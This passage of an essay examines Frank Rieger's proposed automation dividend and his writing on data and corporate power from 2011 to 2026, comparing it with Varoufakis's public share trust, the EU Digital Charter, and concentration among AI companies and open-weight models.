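His more radical idea is employee ownership. He imagines a small country in which one man, Mr K, owns all the robots and companies. Automation lowers everyone else's wages and raises Mr K's profits. If everyone held equal shares in a company that owned those robots, wages would still fall, but income from the shares would more than make up for it. The story is a good argument for spreading ownership, but a weaker one for employee ownership. Staff at a successful software company would gain from their shares, while nurses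 in a public hospital and people without a job would have none.

The economist and former Greek finance minister Varoufakis (2017) comes closer to what the story of Mr K implies in *A Tax on Robots?*. His example is Ken, who drives a harvester for a farmer called Luke and pays taxes and contributions until a robot replaces him. Rieger describes the same loss of a taxpayer, and the farm setting would fit into *Arbeitsfrei*. But Varoufakis calls a robot tax unwieldy and undesirable. He would instead make the big technology companies issue new shares to a public trust, which would pay the dividends to all citizens equally.

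Rieger and Varoufakis also give different reasons for their proposals. Rieger wants a tax on machine work to replace payments that people used to make. Varoufakis argues that taxpayers helped build the companies' capital by funding public research, and users by providing their data, but that neither group has received a return on it. His argument applies even if machines replace nobody. In a 2024 preface, he argued that AI had made the proposal more relevant, because people constantly train the systems that the companies own.

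A trust can be set up without defining a robot, and its income rises with the companies' dividends. But that income would be small at first. If each company issued the trust one new share for every nine existing ones, it would own 10% of each company. If those companies together paid €100 billion a year in dividends, the trust would receive €10 billion, or about €120 a year for each resident of Germany. Companies that reinvest their profits instead of paying dividends would add nothing to this income, although the trust's shares might gain value. Germany would also find it hard to force US-based companies to hand over shares.

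### From the machine tax to AI

Rieger combined two older ideas. One was a "machine tax", which politicians in West Germany and Austria were already discussing around 1980. Its supporters included the West German labour minister Herbert Ehrenberg and the Austrian social affairs minister Alfred Dallinger. Despite the name, the idea was to base employers' social contributions on value added instead of wages, as the levy in the example above does.

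Kind and Ehrenberg-Silies trace the basic income to Thomas Paine, who argued in the 1790s that people born without land deserved compensation. In Germany the Green movement took it up in the 1980s, and a Christian Democrat state premier, Dieter Althaus, backed a version in the 2000s. By 2016 its supporters included the chief executive of Deutsche Telekom. Kind and Ehrenberg-Silies describe the link with digitalisation and automation as new, but Rieger had made it four years earlier, and they also report that in the 1960s the American Robert Theobald wanted a basic income to offset automation. In June 2016, 76.9% of Swiss voters rejected a proposed basic income of 2,500 francs a month for each adult.

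Gates's interview brought the robot tax back into the news in 2017, but the European Parliament declined to pursue the idea, as MLP notes. In 2026, Germany still charges social contributions on wages and pays no automation dividend.

AI has nevertheless revived the argument. In August 2026 MLP, a financial services company, said that a pension reform that ignores AI is incomplete. MLP sells private pension products, so it benefits when people doubt the state pension. The same month, the columnist Maurice Höfgen asked in the Berlin daily taz why the state does not tax productivity gains from machines so that everyone benefits from progress. His headline called for income taxes for machines.

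## Control of data and algorithms in Rieger's work from 2011 to 2026

The taxes discussed so far are based on the wages a machine saves or the value a company adds. Rieger also worries about what companies know about people and what they can do with that knowledge. He and Kurz wrote about this in *Die Datenfresser* in 2011, a year before he proposed the automation dividend. Its introduction already connects personal data with artificial intelligence. Kurz and Rieger write that learning algorithms use every search query and every reaction to improve, so users themselves supply the data that perfects the machines.

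### How a pet website turns data into money

Kurz and Rieger invent MyBelovedPet.com, a social network for pet owners, to show where the profit comes from. They assemble its history from events at real start-ups. Three management consultants start the company. An early investor offers €350,000 for 35% of the shares, which makes the company worth €1 million on paper before it has a website.

Members use the site for free. The site stores cookies (small files with an identification number) in their browsers. Its advertising partners do the same across many other sites, so they can follow one person from a cat forum to a page for finding vets. Advertisers pay a tiny fraction of a cent each time a banner appears, but sometimes tens of cents when somebody clicks on it. The company therefore earns more if it knows who is likely to click. If a click pays 20 cents and one viewer in a thousand clicks,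 a thousand banners bring in 20 cents. If better profiles raise the rate to three in a thousand, the same number of banners brings in 60 cents.

The big payout comes when the founders sell. The buyer sorts members into five groups by how active they are and how much they reveal, and estimates its profit from each over two or three years. It pays €26 for a member of the top group, €9 for one in the second and very little for the rest. The total is €9 million for nearly half a million members, or about €18 each. At those prices, more than half the members would have to belong to the top group, which seems optimistic. How much each owner gains depends on bargaining power. The two private investors triple their money, while each founder gets just under €300,000, slightly more than three years of consulting would have paid, because the investors had imposed hard terms when the company was about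 to run out of cash.

The same data gives the company influence. The company pushes complaints about its sponsors' products down the search results. Police investigating dog fights ask for members' data without a court order. The founders hesitate, but agree after a banker hints that cooperation would help their application for €500,000 from a state investment bank. Later the technical director sends the police a password. The police break up a dog-fighting ring, but members never find out who can look at their profiles.

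Kurz and Rieger advise readers to learn how these businesses make money, decide what they want to keep private, and use encryption, anonymisation software and sensible privacy settings. These steps protect the person who takes them but hardly affect the company, which loses at most €26 of its €9 million when one member leaves. Kurz and Rieger also want new social norms and rules, and their own story suggests that these matter more.

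### "Von Daten und Macht"

Rieger developed the political side of the argument in "Von Daten und Macht" ("On Data and Power"), published in April 2013, after his writing on the automation dividend and before *Arbeitsfrei*. He wrote the essay alone, and it opens *Transparenz und Privatsphäre* by Rieger, Kilian and colleagues (2013), an issue of the journal Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte.

He begins with the end of the dot-com boom, when internet companies needed a new source of income and chose targeted advertising. He concedes that more data improves the results only up to a point. According to studies he mentions, advertisers were not necessarily happier with highly targeted advertising than with roughly targeted advertising, and click rates were not much better. Companies still keep collecting data because storage costs almost nothing and they may later find a profitable correlation.

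Rieger thinks companies like Apple and Google want a lasting hold on their users, and he calls "owning" users the Holy Grail of the new era. They want to give the self-learning algorithms of future products access to people's lives. He expected the next such product to be an "intelligent life companion", with Apple's Siri and Google Now as early attempts. The more of someone's life runs through one company's services, the harder it is to leave and the steadier the company's revenue.

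A company with enough users can also try to mobilise them politically. Google tried this in Germany with a campaign against a law on payments to press publishers. Rieger considered the law ludicrous and the campaign clumsy, but he wanted people to watch whether the method would work against better laws. He also mocked companies that said stricter European data protection would cost jobs, comparing their claim to the legend that capital is a shy deer that bolts as soon as local taxes become less favourable. The comparison suggests how he would answer the objection that a machine tax drives factories abroad, although mocking the objection doesn't show that the factories would stay.

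Rieger is just as critical of the state in the essay. He writes that people give internet companies their data in exchange for useful services, and give the state their data in exchange for a promise of safety that it doesn't keep. Surveillance cameras at best move crime to the next street. He considers reinforced cockpit doors by far the most effective security measure in aviation after 2001, yet airlines delayed them because heavier doors reduce profits. Companies and the state also share the data they collect. Investigators can get data from social networks and phone companies fairly easily, and public authorities sell entries from residents' registers.

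This causes a problem for the automation dividend, which relies on the state to collect the tax and pay out the money. A year after proposing it, Rieger describes governments as dominated by a security ideology and industry lobbying, and he writes that transparency rules and competition law have failed to control the companies. Such a state might never pass a tax on machine work. If it did, tax inspectors might need to know what software each company runs and what that software does. The two positions don't contradict each other, because one can trust a state to collect money without trusting it with personal data. But in 2013 Rieger suggests new grassroots democratic institutions instead, loosely modelled on the idea that public broadcasters stand outside the state. He doesn't specify what powers they would have over companies, and he doesn't mention the dividend.

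### What a machine tax would miss

A transfer of data is much harder to undo than a transfer of machines, because a company that sells its customer file can keep a copy, and so can everyone who buys it, whereas a farmer who sells a harvester no longer has it.

Personal data also differs from harvesters in that it comes from the people it describes, not from a manufacturer who charges for it. These people usually get a free service in return and have no way of knowing whether the exchange is fair. The data still needs work before it is useful. Butollo (2025), in *Der Technologiewettlauf um Künstliche Intelligenz und seine Pathologien*, points out that people have to collect, clean and structure it, and that some of them are click workers in the Global South.

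Combining files can make each more valuable. If a file contains dates of birth, postcodes and sexes but no names, a company with a second file that includes names has a good chance of identifying the people in the first. In the pet story, the buyer also takes over the main competitor and merges both sets of profiles with its own list of magazine subscribers. The buyer regards the website's software and design as replaceable.

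Gates's version of a robot tax would charge MyBelovedPet nothing, since the site replaced no employee. A value-added levy would tax its advertising income. If the company sold €1 million of advertising a year and spent €400,000 on servers and other outside services, it would owe €120,000 at the 20% rate used earlier. But the €9 million sale price wouldn't count as value added, because it is a payment for shares. The levy would apply only later, to the profits the buyer hopes to make from the members, and only if the buyer, which has its headquarters in Dublin in the story, earns them in Germany.

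Even a levy that reached all the money would leave the company in control of the data. The company could still decide which complaints members see, who may look at their profiles and whether they can take their data to a competitor. Lower profits might leave it less money to buy rivals, but the state would need data protection and competition law to restrict what it does with the data. A state that paid citizens a dividend from the levy would also have a reason to want the company's revenue to grow.

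### The Digital Charter

In his 2015 interview, Rieger discussed "walled gardens", online services that keep users within one company's offerings. This was close to his earlier point about owning users. His next known contribution was to the proposed Charter of Digital Fundamental Rights of the European Union.

The law journal Betriebs-Berater (2018) names the instigators of the digital charter as the newspaper editor Giovanni di Lorenzo, the politician Martin Schulz and Frank Schirrmacher, who ran the culture section of the FAZ, along with other experts. In *Digital-Charta soll Kanon europäischer Bürgerrechte neu interpretieren*, Hofmann (2017) says academics, politicians and journalists drafted it. The notice *Charter of digital fundamental rights of the European Union* announced that the initiative would present the text to the European Parliament on 5 December 2016. Wolfgang Kleinwächter,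 another initiator, says in the Goethe-Institut's *Digital Fundamental Rights* that the main motive was to start a discussion.

The preamble to the ZEIT-Stiftung's *Charter of Digital Fundamental Rights of the European Union* (2017) refers to enormous shifts in power between individuals, the state and corporations, which is also the theme of Rieger's 2013 essay. That wording comes from an unofficial English version with amendments from a separate group, so individual clauses may differ from the initiators' text. In this version:

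- **Algorithms:** People whom a public authority's computerised procedure puts at a disadvantage can ask how it works and have a person review the decision.
- **AI:** Only people may take decisions that have ethical implications or set a precedent. A person or company is always responsible for what a self-learning machine does, and legislators must regulate AI in areas where fundamental rights apply.
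- **Work:** Work remains fundamental to people's livelihood and self-realisation. Workers need effective protection, and social principles should guide the change that digitalisation brings.
- **Competition:** Governments should promote open standards and act against abuse of market power.

Like the 2012 proposal, the Charter relies on law to decide how technology affects people. It adds rights that individuals can use to challenge particular decisions, but it contains no machine tax or basic income. Its right to review helps someone whom a program wrongly refuses a benefit, but not a clerk whose job the program takes over and does correctly. The Charter entitles authors and other rights holders to a fair share of what their works earn online, while people whose data earns money for a company get control over how it is used but no share of the proceeds.

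The initiators published a revised draft at the end of April 2018. According to Betriebs-Berater, the draft's first article lists big data and artificial intelligence among the dangers. The draft doesn't include the dividend, but because so many people worked on the text, this doesn't show that Rieger had given up the idea.

### Later talks and interviews

Rieger's 2019 talk on digital conflict zones was about political power. According to re:publica, its main subject was users' rights, which become collateral damage in these conflicts. In one example, opponents dismissed as "remote-controlled" the protests against Article 13, the part of the EU's copyright reform that covered uploads to online platforms. Rieger had warned in 2013 that Google might mobilise its users against regulation, but now he was defending protesters against the suspicion that somebody had mobilised them. Both worries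 can be justified, and deciding which one applies to a particular protest requires evidence about that protest.

The show notes for the Deep Future conversation with Rieger, recorded in June 2024, focus on keeping governments from becoming surveillance states, which continues the criticism of the state in his 2013 essay. The host describes activists who have won some fights and are losing ground in others. Neither the notes nor the re:publica announcement mentions the automation dividend, generative AI or the distribution of income, so they don't show whether Rieger would propose the same tax since the arrival of ChatGPT.

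### Concentration among AI companies

Others have examined whether AI concentrates power as Rieger expected. Butollo reports that about a quarter of employees in Germany already used generative AI at work in 2024. He argues that leadership in AI depends on data, computing power and highly qualified staff, and that big technology companies are best placed to obtain all three. Their models also improve as more people use them, which gives an advantage to companies that already have many users.

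Rieger wrote in 2013 that hoarding data cost almost nothing. Training a large language model on that data, however, is expensive. Butollo cites estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 needed about ten times as much training data as its predecessor and fifty times as much energy, and that the training cost $100 million. A company with valuable data therefore has to own or rent a great many machines to make full use of it. Amazon and Microsoft dominate cloud computing, the business of renting out such machines, and so earn a share of their customers' productivity gains. Rieger's concerns about data and machines now overlap more, because the same few companies own much of the data and many of the machines.

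Butollo adds that using a model doesn't wear it out, so its owner's profit depends on how dependent customers become and how well the owner can charge for access. This is very close to what Rieger meant by owning users. These are reasons to expect concentration, but they don't measure how far it has gone. Butollo also describes intense competition between several rich companies, which gives customers more choice than a monopoly would. He warns that the huge investments may not pay off, in which case some owners of AI would lose money.

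### What open-weight models change

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the numbers set during its training, so that anyone with suitable computers can run and adapt it. A well-known example is R1, which the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released in January 2025. Butollo judged it at least as capable as OpenAI's model at the time, although DeepSeek had used much less computing power to train it.

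Open-weight models weaken the position of owners of closed models even with customers who never use the open ones. Suppose an insurer pays €100,000 a year for access to a closed model, and running an equally good open-weight model would cost it €120,000, including staff. The provider can't charge much more than €120,000 without losing the insurer. Competition limits the price the machine's owner can charge, just as competition with a machine forced the worker to accept €17 an hour. The insurer can also run the open-weight model on its own computers and keep its customers' data in-house.

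But the insurer still depends on somebody to train the next model. DeepSeek needed many advanced chips despite its savings, and Butollo notes that investment in data centres kept rising after R1 appeared. An insurer without enough computers of its own has to rent them, quite possibly from Amazon or Microsoft. The published numbers also don't include the training data or the developer's relationship with its users. A phone maker whose assistant already has data on someone's calendar, contacts and shopping habits keeps that advantage when a rival publishes a better model.

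Open weights do even less for the people whose work the model takes over. If the insurer replaces forty clerks with an open-weight model, it saves the same wages as with an equally good closed model, and it may pay less for the software. Some of the gain then moves from the AI company to the insurer's owners, or to its customers if competition forces premiums down. The clerks get a share only if they are owners or customers themselves, or if a contract or law gives them one.
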